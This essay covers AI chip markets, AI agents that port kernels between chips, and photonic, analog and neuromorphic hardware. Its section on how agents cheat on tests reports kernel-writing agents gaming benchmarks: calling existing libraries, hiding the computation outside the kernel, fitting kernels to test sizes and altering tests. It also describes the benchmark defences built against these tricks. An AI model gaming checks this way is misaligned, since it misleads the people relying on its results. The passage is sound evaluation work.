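Large systems also have to run reliably, and a buyer may avoid a supplier for years after one bad experience. Microsoft bought AMD's MI300X in 2023, then skipped the next two generations. Shan and colleagues blame unreliable memory from Samsung as well as poor software, so better kernels alone would not have kept Microsoft as a customer.

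Helios brings new risks of this kind. In each rack, 1,728 cables connect the network switches to the sockets at the back. If each cable had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being faulty, 82% of racks would have at least one bad cable. Nvidia had trouble with similar cables in its Blackwell racks and removed them from the compute trays of its next system, Vera Rubin, but AMD learned of this too late to do the same. AMD's signals also fade in the rack's copper wiring, so up to 85% of the links need an extra chip to restore the signal, which adds over 550 chips per rack. Shan and colleagues described the start of production in July as slow and troubled, but AMD said in November that it was going to plan. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

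### Contracts, loans and early decisions

OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing on long contracts, which keep it on the same chips for several years (Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*). Such contracts matter less while capacity is growing quickly, because a laboratory can leave its old models on the old chips and choose other chips for the rest. A contract for future deliveries is a bigger obstacle to switching, because a buyer that has promised to install 6 gigawatts of one company's GPUs has less money, electricity and building space for anyone else's.

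Money is becoming scarcer even for the largest companies. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the five companies' combined capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. A buyer that has to borrow may prefer a supplier that can help with financing. The Information's *Nvidia's Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* argues that Nvidia has good reason to invest in smaller cloud and AI companies, because some of its largest customers may buy less over time. Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments, including those to customers, at $540 billion. A start-up with a better device could not offer financing on this scale, but a large buyer could lend the start-up money instead.

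Buyers must also choose their chips long before anyone knows which models will run on them. Most of the MI455-type chips that Meta has ordered are a smaller version with four computing chiplets instead of eight and six stacks of memory instead of twelve. The stacks are also shorter, so the chip has about 144 gigabytes of memory, a third of the full version's 432. Meta's recommendation team picked this design because it wanted more CPU capacity per GPU. TBD Lab, Meta's group for advanced language models, did not exist yet and so could not object.

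Shan and colleagues say that TBD Lab has no interest in the smaller chip, and they expect AMD to lose much of its business at Meta because of the choice. They also write that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began to reconsider the company's infrastructure strategy after they criticised it. They sell advice to the industry and may overrate their influence. Still, the specifications show how one team's decision can make a 6-gigawatt agreement much less useful to another team.

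### Faster, or just less predictable?

Large buyers have a reason to try a second supplier even if it is no better than the first. If Nvidia cuts its prices by 10% because a buyer has a credible alternative, a company with a $50 billion chip budget saves $5 billion, far more than the cost of porting its software. Zuckerberg described the AMD agreement as a step towards diversifying Meta's computing. This motive helps a challenger get its first big order, which is often the hardest to get. But a buyer that mainly wants a lower price from Nvidia can stop switching once it has moved a small share of its orders.

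Some of the largest buyers also have their own chips to protect. To win Google's business, a new device would have to be better value than Google's TPUs, whose cost to Google doesn't include Nvidia's profit margin. Google's engineers would probably keep improving TPUs in the meantime.

With so few buyers, the speed of adoption is hard to predict, because both a standstill and a sudden jump are more likely than in a market with many buyers. Suppose five equal companies make up the whole market, and each has a 30% chance of moving all its spending to a tenfold better device in the first year. On average 30% of spending moves, the same as with a thousand small buyers who face the same odds. With a thousand buyers, the share would almost certainly be close to 30%, and average computing per dollar would rise about 3.7-fold. With five, there is a 17% chance that nobody moves and a 16% chance that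 at least three do, which would raise average computing per dollar 6.4-fold or more.

Real buyers also watch one another, which makes very fast or very slow adoption even more likely. If the first buyer reports good results, the others may follow within months, using software that the first buyer paid for. If its experience is like Microsoft's with the MI300X, they may all wait for the next generation.

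Large buyers are more likely to adopt a new device quickly if its advantage is large. A buyer that waits a year for a device 1.5 times as good gives up a third of that year's spending, and may reasonably accept this loss to avoid unreliable machines. If the device is ten times as good, waiting wastes 90% of the year's spending, and a competitor that does not wait can train much larger models for the same money. Even so, about a year passed between OpenAI's order and its first Helios racks, and large deliveries will take at least another year. If existing hardware improves by 35% a year, a tenfold advantage would shrink to 5.5-fold in those two years.

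## AI agents that port software between chips

Part of this delay comes from writing kernels for a new chip, and AI agents now do much of that work. An agent is a language model that can run tools such as compilers and decide what to do next from the results. Porting suits agents because they can check the new version of an operator themselves, by comparing its output with the old version's and timing how fast it runs.

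### How TritorX fills in PyTorch's table

Meta's TritorX system writes PyTorch operators for the company's MTIA chips in Triton, a portable kernel language. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop TritorX runs for each operator.

1. TritorX gives a language model the operator's documentation and three finished examples. The model writes one or more kernels and a wrapper, the Python function that PyTorch calls to start them.
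2. A linter, which inspects code without running it, looks for commands that MTIA lacks and for forbidden shortcuts. If it finds any, the model gets a list of them and writes a new version.
3. The compiler translates the kernel into MTIA's instructions.
4. TritorX runs the kernel on an MTIA chip with a test input, and runs PyTorch's existing CPU version on the same input. The two results must agree to within a tolerance that depends on the number format. Then it tries the next input.
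5. At the first failure, TritorX stops testing and tells the model what went wrong. It may send a summary of the compiler's error messages, a debugger's report on a crash, or a sample of the wrong output next to the right one. The model then writes a new version.

The loop ends when the kernel passes every test or the model has had 15 tries. An operator that still fails gets up to two more rounds.

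Detailed error messages help the model learn a new chip's rules. For example, MTIA can only read and write memory in blocks aligned to multiples of 32 bytes, and a model that has mostly seen code for GPUs will break this rule. Meta's engineers first tried to put all such rules in the prompt, but this took a lot of manual work, and documentation for a new chip tends to lag behind the chip. They had more success with a compiler whose error messages identify exactly which rule a kernel broke.

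TritorX produced working kernels for 481 of 568 operators, or 84.7%. Hammond and colleagues counted an operator only if it passed all of its tests, which numbered over 20,000 across all operators. With 200 MTIA chips, 95% of a run finished within two hours, and the rest took another six to eight. The 84.7% combines many runs, and a single run with the better of two models covered 72.0%. The team had removed 61 operators from the list beforehand, such as those that use complex numbers, which MTIA does not support. The two models, CWM and GPT-OSS 120B, were open models from 2025, so a current model would probably do better.

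Some kernels that passed PyTorch's tests failed on inputs from real models. Hammond and colleagues recorded the inputs to operators in four real models and ran the finished kernels on them. Between 80% and 84% of the kernels passed. This rose to 87–100% after more rounds of the loop with the recorded inputs as tests. But some operators had no finished kernel to start from, and each of the four models still lacked between 13% and 20% of the operators it needed.

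A new chip with 85% of the operators it needs is much less than 85% ready, because even one missing operator can force part of the work onto other machines. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) reports that the company's advertising models use over 200 operators just to prepare data. If Meta's MTIA chip lacks one of them, the company may have to prepare the data on separate CPU servers and send it across the network. For one model, this raised the 99th-percentile response time from 61 to 97 milliseconds, against a limit of about 100. Still, writing the remaining 15% of operators is a far smaller job for human engineers than writing all of them.

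TritorX can also write kernels before the chip exists. In one run, Hammond and colleagues replaced the MTIA chips with a simulator of a future generation, and the agent covered 73.1% of the operators, about the same as in a single run on the existing chip. Meta's engineers also learned from the failures which features the compiler and the chip still lacked, while they could change the design. This kind of simulator can check whether results are correct but doesn't predict speed well, so the kernels still need tuning once the chip arrives.

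The agent needs a compiler, so Meta's engineers first had to adapt Triton to MTIA. For instance, they assigned tiles to the chip's grid of 64 processing elements, whereas a GPU would assign them to groups of threads. TritorX then wrote the missing operators on top of that compiler.

### From correct kernels to fast ones

TritorX does not optimise kernels for speed, but KernelEvolve, another Meta system, does. It keeps many versions of a kernel, measures each with profilers, and chooses which to develop further. It also stores notes on each chip, including MTIA, whose details do not appear in the public code that language models learn from. Its kernels gave correct results for all 480 combinations of 160 operators and three kinds of chip (Nvidia's, AMD's and MTIA). Experts needed two to eight weeks to optimise a kernel for one chip, and KernelEvolve reduced this to hours.

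The kernels ran up to 17 times as fast as PyTorch's versions. This best case is weak evidence about how agents compare with experts, because experts may never have optimised PyTorch's versions of obscure operators.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested Google's MaxKernel on 50 tasks for the TPU v6e, using the model Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the model wrote 100 versions of each kernel without feedback, it solved only 10 tasks. With a loop of planning, compiling, testing and measuring, a typical run solved 48. The best of five runs solved all 50, with code that was on average 1.62 times as fast as code from Google's compiler, XLA. On 16 of the tasks, though, MaxKernel found nothing faster than XLA's version.

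Eight of the tasks had kernels that experts had tuned by hand. On these, MaxKernel's kernels averaged 2.69 times XLA's speed, and the experts' averaged 2.43 times. (The paper's introduction gives 2.32 and 2.02, but the individual results support the higher pair.) Results varied widely between tasks. MaxKernel's kernel was 2.8 times as fast as the experts' on paged attention, which keeps the KV cache in small blocks, but 3.3 times slower on a variant for requests of unequal length. A company could run both versions and keep the faster one, but only if somebody has written the expert version.

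### How agents cheat on tests

An agent asked to write a fast kernel with the right output may produce that output without writing the kernel. The simplest way is to have the wrapper call PyTorch's existing version of the operator. This is useless on a new chip, because PyTorch either has no version for that chip or silently runs the operator on the CPU. In a speed test, the agent's score then reflects the speed of a kernel that someone else wrote.

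*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) and *KERNELSHIFT* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026) test kernel-writing agents and guard against several such tricks.

| Shortcut | Defence | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| The wrapper calls an existing library | Search the code for forbidden calls | Hammond and colleagues, Zang and colleagues |
| The kernel runs, but other code produces the result | Run it again with the kernel switched off | Zang and colleagues |
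| The kernel works only for the sizes in the test | Hide the sizes from the agent | Huang and colleagues |
| The agent changes the tests | Write the tests first and lock them | Wang and colleagues |
| The kernel uses several cores against a rival on one | Reject kernels with more than one thread | Huang and colleagues |

In the second defence, the tester replaces the kernel with an empty one and runs the program again. Suppose an agent has to write a kernel that adds two lists. It instead writes one that does nothing useful and has the wrapper compute the sum, disguised so that a search of the code misses it. The original program gives the correct sum. It still does so with the empty kernel, which proves that the kernel was never needed. If the kernel had been adding the lists, the second run would have failed.

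Zang and colleagues' checks caught 13 such submissions when models had one try at each operator and 30 when they had five. A further check used a profiler to confirm that the chip ran a Triton kernel, but it worked only on Nvidia's hardware because the other platforms had no equivalent profiler. Cheating is therefore harder to detect on non-Nvidia chips, where buyers most need reliable results.

Loose tolerances can also let honest mistakes pass. MaxKernel's tests accept results that differ from the reference by about 1% on most tasks and up to about 10% on a few. Errors of that size might be harmless rounding, or might build up over dozens of layers and spoil a model's answers. The surest way to find out is to test the complete model. Huang and colleagues tested two language models with agent-written kernels and found that they predicted text as well as before.

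### Three days on AMD's MI355X

Anthropic's weekend port to AMD's MI355X is the best-known port by an agent. In July 2026, Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said that one engineer had connected a rack of the chips to Claude and told it to bring up the machine, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*. Anthropic had expected a big project, but by Monday the engineer reportedly had a graph showing that the model's speed on the new chips had climbed all weekend.

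Anthropic gave figures, probably for the same port, in a presentation to investors before its shares went on sale in November. Claude Mythos Preview reached usable performance in about three days, while Anthropic says traditional methods take 6 to 12 months. Claude ported or wrote close to 100% of the kernels, according to 新浪网's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026).

A footnote to the presentation limits the result to prompt processing for a single model, so the port covered only part of inference and no training. Prompt processing is the easier half of inference to port because it consists mostly of large matrix multiplications. A large service also has to generate replies and pass data between machines, which is where Shan and colleagues found many of AMD's worst faults.

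Three days is 60 to 120 times shorter than 6 to 12 months, but the two periods may not cover the same work. Dozens of engineers usually take 6 to 12 months to support a new chip, while the three-day port covered one stage of one model. The reports also don't specify how fast "usable" is. Anthropic was selling shares, and AMD had agreed to invest in it, so both had reasons to present the port favourably. Even a tenfold speedup would matter a great deal, though. If Nvidia's price-performance improves by 35% a year, a rival's 1.5-fold lead lasts about 16 months. A nine-month port uses up more than half of that time, a one-month port about 6%, and a three-day port less than 1%.

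AMD's chips are also easy to port CUDA software to because they are GPUs, HIP closely resembles CUDA, and an agent can learn from years of public code for both. SemiAnalysis argues that AMD is better suited than its rivals to work by agents because its compiler and most of its kernels are open source. An agent that gets a strange error on an AMD GPU can read the compiler's code to find the cause, which it cannot do with Nvidia's closed-source cuBLAS library.

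Press reports disagree about what the port means for Nvidia. Downing (2026) argues in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* that CUDA matters less if AI can write the low-level code that ties models to Nvidia. 新浪网 cautions that one port of limited scope can't show whether CUDA's advantage will change fundamentally. More evidence should follow, since AMD and Anthropic plan to use Claude for several years to optimise programs for AMD's GPUs and speed up ROCm's development.

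### The same task on six platforms

Anthropic chose which port to report, so its success is weak evidence of how often such ports work. Zang and colleagues tested agents more systematically by giving several of them the same 110 PyTorch operators to write in Triton for an Nvidia A100, for chips from the Chinese companies Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX, and for two platforms whose makers wanted to stay anonymous. Each operator had a time limit of 30 minutes.

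The table shows three of the tested combinations. Claude Code is Anthropic's general programming agent, and AutoKernel is an agent specialised in kernels. The speed column compares the correct kernels with each platform's existing versions of the same operators.

| Platform | Claude Code with Opus 4.6, correct | Speed of those kernels | Claude Code with Qwen3.5-27b, correct | AutoKernel with GLM-5.0, correct |
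|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 92% | 0.86 | 80% | 87% |
| Moore Threads | 93% | 0.80 | 75% | 56% |
| Hygon | 88% | 0.87 | 75% | 64% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 83% | 0.83 | 23% | 25% |
| Anonymous platform A | 89% | 0.18 | 78% | 53% |
| Anonymous platform B | 96% | 0.89 | 82% | 59% |

AutoKernel's score fell from 87% on Nvidia's chip to 25% on Iluvatar's. The same model, GLM-5.0, also fell from 72% to 37% when run through Claude Code, so the agent's design was only part of the reason. Much of the difficulty came from the platforms' software. Iluvatar's compiler sometimes hung or crashed, and at least 10 of the 110 operators ran into unsupported commands or number formats. Moore Threads' compiler repeatedly rejected code that mixed 32-bit and 64-bit integers.

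The strongest model, Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, did much better on these problems and got at least 83% of the operators right on every platform. On non-Nvidia chips, it used 1.27 to 2.06 times as many tokens and 1.67 to 2.00 times as much time as on Nvidia's A100. On platform A, the 110 operators took 173 million tokens and 18 hours, compared with 84 million and 9 hours on the A100.

The cost of the extra tokens is a small obstacle. The whole study used about 15 billion tokens and cost about $20,000, or $1.33 per million. At that average price, the work on platform A cost around $230. Opus is more expensive than the other models, but even at ten times the average price the bill would be $2,300, less than an expert earns in the weeks a single kernel can take.

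Slow kernels are a bigger problem. On platform A, Opus's kernels were nearly always correct but ran at less than a fifth of the speed of the platform's own kernels. On the A100, Zang and colleagues also asked for replacements for 50 cuBLAS routines. Opus got 94% of them right, at about half of cuBLAS's speed. In the switching rule, an agent that did equally well on a new chip would give a *u* of about 0.5, so a chip twice as good as Nvidia's on paper would be no better in practice. A large buyer would still want experts, or much longer runs of the agent, for the few kernels that take up most of the running time.

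Agents also had trouble with operators from the serving engine vLLM, which have less standard definitions. Opus 4.6 got 68% of these right. Opus and GLM-5.0 both failed in each of two agents on 13 of the 50 operators, including forms of paged attention and operators for mixture-of-experts models.

The study tested four models: Opus 4.6, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5-27b and MiniMax M-2.5. All four date from early 2026, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models. The gap between Opus and the other three suggests that a better model solves much of the portability problem by itself. But a better model cannot fix a compiler that crashes unless it has access to the compiler's code.

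### When the programming model changes

All six platforms accept Triton, so an agent could start from the same kind of code on each. KernelShift, a November 2026 benchmark by Huang and colleagues, tests what happens when the best way to write a kernel changes. It uses Arm CPUs, which have gained new instructions over the years. The older Neon instructions work on short, fixed-length lists of numbers. SVE lets the length vary from chip to chip, and SVE2 adds more operations of the same type. SME2 is a bigger change because it works on tiles of a matrix.

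With list instructions, a kernel might multiply four numbers from one list by four from another and get four products. SME2 can take four numbers from a column of matrix A and four from a row of matrix B, multiply every number in the first group by every number in the second, and add the 16 products to a tile of the output. (Real tiles are usually larger.) To get this benefit, a programmer has to change the order in which the data arrives and the loops around the instruction, as well as the instruction itself.

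On SVE, which is well established, the best agents beat general-purpose libraries, reaching 2.74 times the speed of ncnn, a library for phones, and 1.95 times that of llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models. The best agent reached only 0.70 times the speed of Arm's own hand-tuned kernels. Huang and colleagues found that agents gained most where the existing kernel was poor. In one case, llama.cpp's kernel was only 1.3 times as fast as unoptimised code, and the agents' kernels were typically six times as fast as llama.cpp's. Where llama.cpp's kernels were 25 to 29 times as fast as unoptimised code, the agents' kernels reached 57–69% of llama.cpp's speed.

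Huang and colleagues tested how well the agents adapted by giving them six matrix and related kernels for SVE and six for SME2. The speeds in the table are relative to Arm's hand-tuned kernels for the same instructions.

| Model | Speed with SVE | Speed with SME2 | SME2 kernels that used matrix tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 15 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 5 of 18 |
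| GLM-5.3 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 5 of 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.21 | 0.09 | 1 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0.18 | 0.07 | No figure |

Most of the slow kernels were correct but written in the old style. On one matrix multiplication, Opus 4.8 used the tiles and reached 94% of the expert's speed, while Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used only list instructions and reached 6% and 5%. The smaller step from SVE to SVE2 made almost no difference to any model Huang and colleagues tested on it.

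Giving an agent access to new chip instructions can make its kernels slower. On an Apple M4, GPT-5.6-luna's kernels reached 0.141 of the speed of the expert's code when it could use only Neon instructions, but 0.085 when it could also use all of the newer SME2 instructions. It tried SME2, failed to get the code to compile or give correct results, and sometimes fell back on plain code that was slower than its Neon version. In a similar test, giving the agent Arm's documentation raised the speed from 0.083 to 0.130, but mainly because the agent went back to Neon. A list of common SME2 mistakes, with examples, doubled the speed to 0.167, although 5 of the 20 kernels got slower.

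GPT-5.6-luna was one of the weakest models in the study, and each agent could use its tools only 40 times. Opus 4.8's results show that some models can already make this kind of change, though less consistently, since Opus's SME2 speed varied a lot between repeated runs.

One advantage of agents over a general library is that they can write kernels for just one model on one chip. Huang and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 write 18 kernels for the exact matrix sizes of two language models on an Amazon Graviton4. The models then processed prompts 1.30 to 1.57 times as fast as with llama.cpp's best code, and generated text 1.04 to 1.10 times as fast. Nvidia's customers can make such gains too, so this advantage does not favour new chips in particular.

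### Chips without a compiler

A start-up's first chip may have no Triton, no PyTorch support and no public code. KernelCraft is an agent system for such chips. It gives a language model the chip's documentation, an assembler-level compiler and a simulator, and has it write kernels in the chip's own instructions. The model has to calculate every memory address and schedule every transfer, much as programmers of the Cell processor had to.

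In *Contour*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried KernelCraft on two research accelerators. It produced a correct kernel in 12 of 20 cases on Gemmini, an established design, and in 5 of 18 on PLENA, a recent one. On PLENA, the model used about four times as many tokens working out how the chip behaved and repairing faulty programs as it did speeding up correct ones. It also started each kernel from scratch, without what it had learned about the chip's memory from the previous one.

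Gao and colleagues' system, Contour, addresses this by generating a compiler once for each chip from a formal description of what each instruction does. Other software can extract this description from the chip's circuit design. For each kernel, the compiler lists choices, such as the tile size and which data to keep in fast memory. The agent picks values, and the compiler fills in the rest and writes the code, so the agent can no longer write an illegal program. The agent then gets back a measurement of how fast the code runs.

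With Contour, an agent produced correct kernels in all 38 cases. Where both systems succeeded, Contour's kernels were 2.86 times as fast as KernelCraft's on Gemmini and 1.13 times as fast on PLENA. They were also 1.17 times as fast as those from Gemmini's own library, which uses expert-written rules to choose tiles. On PLENA, Contour needed 83% fewer tokens for each correct kernel.

But the agent can use only the choices on the list, so it can't use a chip feature that the compiler doesn't support. Gao and colleagues therefore let a second agent add new choices to the compiler when progress stops. Contour keeps an addition only if the compiler's default code stays exactly the same, every new setting gives correct results, and at least one kernel becomes faster. On VTA, an older open-source accelerator that already had a compiler, kernels found with the new choices were 4.14 times as fast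 as those found without them.

These are small research designs, and getting a kernel to work in a simulator is much easier than running a data centre full of chips. But Contour suggests that a precise description of the instructions and a simulator may be enough to get the first kernels running on an unusual digital chip, and the chip's maker needs both to design it anyway. The maker would still need communication between chips, support in serving engines and nightly tests, and none of these studies had an agent build them.

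## Programming photonic, analog and brain-inspired processors

The unusual chips in the Contour tests still did exact digital arithmetic. Photonic and analog in-memory processors do the same multiplications as a GPU, but with errors that vary from run to run. Brain-inspired and thermodynamic processors work so differently that most of today's models would have to be redesigned to run on them.

### Multiplying with light

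A photonic processor can multiply two numbers by dimming a beam of light twice. For 0.5 times 0.8, one modulator lets half the light through and a second lets 80% of that through, so a detector measures 40% of the original brightness. If several such beams fall on the same detector, their brightness adds up to one entry of a matrix product.

In *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) connected a chip with nine inputs and three outputs to PyTorch and ran two small image-recognition networks on it. The chip did 97.5% of the work in one network and 99% in the other, and ordinary electronics did the rest.

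A single measurement of a matrix product was off by 19.4% on average. Averaging four measurements cut the error to 10.9% but took four times as long. It also raised the first network's accuracy in recognising handwritten digits from 91% to about 98%. The second network, which sorted small colour photographs into ten categories, got 72% of 400 test images right.

That network ends in a layer with 8,192 inputs and 10 outputs, so software has to cut the layer into at least 3,644 pieces to fit the chip. Loading the weights for each piece takes 62 milliseconds, or almost four minutes for the whole layer. Software can spread this delay over all the images by passing them through one piece before loading the next. Most of the delay comes from the control electronics, which engineers could improve. Cutting up a layer also affects accuracy, because systematic errors accumulate when the computer adds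 up the pieces, while random ones partly cancel. Running only this layer digitally raised accuracy by 6%.

Every input has to be converted to an analog signal, and every output has to be converted back to digital. An array with *n* inputs and *n* outputs does *n*² multiplications for 2*n* conversions, or *n*/2 multiplications per conversion, which is 64 for a 128-by-128 array. Meyer and colleagues' chip does only about two. They project that their system would do 0.022 trillion operations per joule, compared with a peak of about 5.65 trillion for Nvidia's H200. Their figure is low mostly because of the converters and amplifiers, and larger arrays would narrow the gap. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of transformers on optical hardware, which found that such hardware saves energy mainly with large models and large batches.

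The US company Lightmatter has built a much larger photonic processor, with four 128-by-128 arrays, according to *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025). Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* reports that the processor ran the image network ResNet and the language model BERT without retraining, with nearly the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic. Developers program it through PyTorch or TensorFlow.

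Lightmatter reached this accuracy partly by giving each block of numbers a shared scale, much as DeepSeek did with its 8-bit numbers. For example, the block (0.02, 0.5, 4) enters the chip as (0.005, 0.125, 1), and the computer then multiplies the result by 4. The chip also amplifies its outputs before digitising them, to preserve small differences.

Lightmatter's photonic processor does 65.5 trillion operations a second on 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light, which is 0.82 trillion operations per joule. Nvidia's B200 does 2.25 trillion 16-bit operations per joule at its peak. The comparison is rough because the number formats differ, but the photonic processor does not appear to have an efficiency advantage, even before counting the rest of the server. Lightmatter now concentrates on optical links between chips. It points out that moving data would limit efficiency even if the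 arithmetic took almost no energy.

### Computing inside the memory

An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, which determines how much current flows at a given voltage. The inputs are voltages, so a cell with conductance 2 and an input of 3 passes a current of 6. The currents from all the cells in a column add up in a shared wire. The weights never have to move, which saves most of the energy a GPU uses to fetch them.

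However, the cells do not hold their values exactly, and the values drift over time. The converters at the edges of the array also add errors. For example, a 4-bit converter can distinguish only 16 levels. If one column outputs 8 and the others stay below 1, a range wide enough for the 8 has steps of about 1, so most of the small outputs round to zero. A narrower range would have finer steps but would cut off the 8.

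*Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) simulated how these errors affect existing models. With normal arithmetic, Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, scored 74.4% on a set of multiple-choice tests. It scored 27.0%, close to guessing, on simulated arrays with 6-bit output converters one day after the weights were loaded.

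Each chip also has its own errors, so engineers have to calibrate chips individually. Meyer and colleagues measured how each modulator responded to voltage and corrected for light leaking between channels. Lightmatter's processor has to continuously control about a million optical components because they are sensitive to temperature. Software can do some of this work. *Emerging integrated photonic neural network technologies for artificial intelligence* describes a 2025 method that learned to calibrate an optical system within 21 rounds and cut its errors by 78%. Still, an operator with 10,000 such chips would have to maintain 10,000 sets of corrections and distinguish failing chips from noisy ones.

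### What hardware-aware training costs

Developers can also train a model to tolerate a device's errors, a method called hardware-aware training. In *Analog Foundation Models* (2025), Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, most of them at IBM, adapted two already trained language models this way.

1. The original model writes 20 billion tokens of text, because the researchers do not have its training data.
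2. A copy of the model trains to predict the same probabilities for each next token as the original. During each forward pass, the software rounds the inputs and outputs to 8 bits and adds random noise to the weights.
3. The backward pass uses the weights without noise to calculate how to change them.
4. After each change, the software clips unusually large weights. The rest can then use more of the memory cells' range, where noise matters less.

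The clipping helped more than the noise, but the two worked best together. Büchel and colleagues then tested the models with simulated errors based on measurements of a real 64-core chip.

| Test | Original | Original with chip noise | After hardware-aware training, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, average of nine tests | 70.0% | 62.0% | 66.2% |
| Phi-3-mini, school maths | 79.9% | 58.5% | 71.4% |
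| Phi-3-mini, harmful prompts refused | 82.0% | 73.3% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, average of nine tests | 45.5% | 35.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, school maths | 45.8% | 22.6% | 30.8% |

Noise made Phi-3-mini worse at refusing harmful prompts as well as at maths, so a developer would have to repeat safety tests after moving a model to such a chip. Retraining also has side effects, as the retrained Llama model refused 16.7% of harmless prompts with noise, while the original refused 8.0% without noise.

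The analog version also has to compete with low-precision digital arithmetic. The best 4-bit digital version of Phi-3-mini averaged 67.6% on the nine tests, slightly more than the retrained analog version, and Blackwell GPUs have circuits for 4-bit numbers.

Retraining Phi-3-mini took about 230 hours on 96 V100s, Nvidia GPUs from 2017. That equals about 3,700 hours on a single A100, by Büchel and colleagues' comparison of the two chips, and would cost about $7,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Retraining a model a hundred times as large might cost $700,000. The method uses less than 1% as many tokens as the original training, and the simulated errors make the main operation about three times slower, so retraining should take at most a few percent of the original computing. A large laboratory could easily afford that, and would probably be more concerned about the loss of accuracy and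 the extra weeks before each release.

Retraining only a few additional weights requires even fewer resources. In the method that Li (2026) describes, the main weights stay fixed in the analog arrays and small digital additions correct for the errors, with an overhead of 4% per layer. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) addresses how to train such additions despite errors in the analog calculations.

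### Avoiding retraining altogether

Karfakis and Gupta recovered most of the lost accuracy without any training. They multiply each layer's weights by a matrix that spreads large values over many columns, then undo the change digitally. For four columns, one such matrix has −½ on its diagonal and ½ everywhere else. It turns the outputs (8, 0, 0, 0) into (−4, 4, 4, 4), so the converter needs only half the range. Multiplying by the same matrix again restores (8, 0, 0, 0). They apply a similar change to the inputs and subtract each input's average, whose effect they can calculate in advance.

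This raised Phi-4's score from 27.0% to 72.2%. In Büchel and colleagues' setting, Phi-3-mini scored 78.4% on four tests, compared with 79.7% after hardware-aware training. Smaller language models still lost more accuracy. The method increases the number of operations by less than 1%, so the porting cost *F* for existing models may be much lower than it seemed in 2025.

These language-model results all come from simulations. Phi-4 would fill over 50,000 arrays of the size Karfakis and Gupta assume. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (2023) describes running a speech model on analog hardware, but that model had only 45 million weights, about a three-hundredth as many as Phi-4. The chip had no digital cores, so the researchers did some of the remaining computation off the chip. Karfakis and Gupta cite projections that analog systems could be 40 to 140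 times as energy-efficient as an A100, but they leave the effect of their own method on a whole system to future work.

### The work that stays digital

If a device speeds up 80% of the work 100 times and the rest not at all, the whole runs 4.8 times faster. Amdahl's law gives the general rule. When a device speeds up a share *p* of the running time *k* times, the whole job runs

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

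times as fast. The table assumes a device that is 100 times faster and costs the same as the hardware it replaces.

| Share of running time sped up 100 times | Speed of the whole job | Years of progress at 35% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.8 times | 5.2 |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 7.4 |
| 96% | 20 times | 10.0 |
| 99% | 50 times | 13.1 |
| 100% | 100 times | 15.3 |

Even a hundredfold improvement in matrix multiplication therefore causes a ten-year jump only if matrix multiplication takes up at least 96% of the running time. Meyer and colleagues' 99% does not show that this condition is met, because it is a share of the operations, not of the running time.

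Attention is the main obstacle to running language models on analog arrays. An analog array works well with weights that stay the same, but attention multiplies numbers that the model has only just calculated. Büchel and colleagues leave attention to digital circuits, as do Karfakis and Gupta.

Analog arrays that made reading the weights from memory unnecessary could speed up a single conversation much more than a busy server. Llama 3.1 405B has 810 gigabytes of weights at 16 bits each. For each token, a B200 needs 101 milliseconds to read them and 6.5 milliseconds to read the KV cache of a 100,000-token conversation. Without the weights to read, one conversation could run almost 17 times faster. But a busy server reads the weights once for many users. With 32 conversations of that length, reading the caches takes 206 milliseconds, so removing the 101 milliseconds for the weights makes the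 server only 1.5 times faster.

Büchel and colleagues also consider analog in-memory chips rather unsuitable for training, so GPUs would keep that part of the market.

### Brain-inspired chips and a different language model

Developers can avoid this limit by changing the model so that the device can run all of it. *Prospects of photonic computing for artificial intelligence* (Zhou and Dong, 2026) describes the choice in optical hardware between building faster matrix multipliers and building complete optical neural networks. Brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, chips generally require models adapted to run entirely on the chip.

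Intel's Loihi 2 has 120 small cores that simulate neurons, and each neuron keeps its own state. Intel designed the chip for event-driven programs, in which a neuron sends messages to others only when its state meets some condition, and neurons that receive nothing can stay idle. PyTorch has no natural way to express such programs, since it applies each operation to a whole array of numbers.

In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) therefore started from an unusual language model with 370 million parameters. Within a layer's weight matrix, every weight is −*c*, 0 or *c*, so the chip can add, subtract or skip each input instead of multiplying. The model keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. They still had to write low-level code for the neurons, convert the model to whole-number arithmetic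 and replace one of its functions with a table of values. A neuron has no access to its neighbours' states, so adding up the squares of a layer's outputs required extra neurons.

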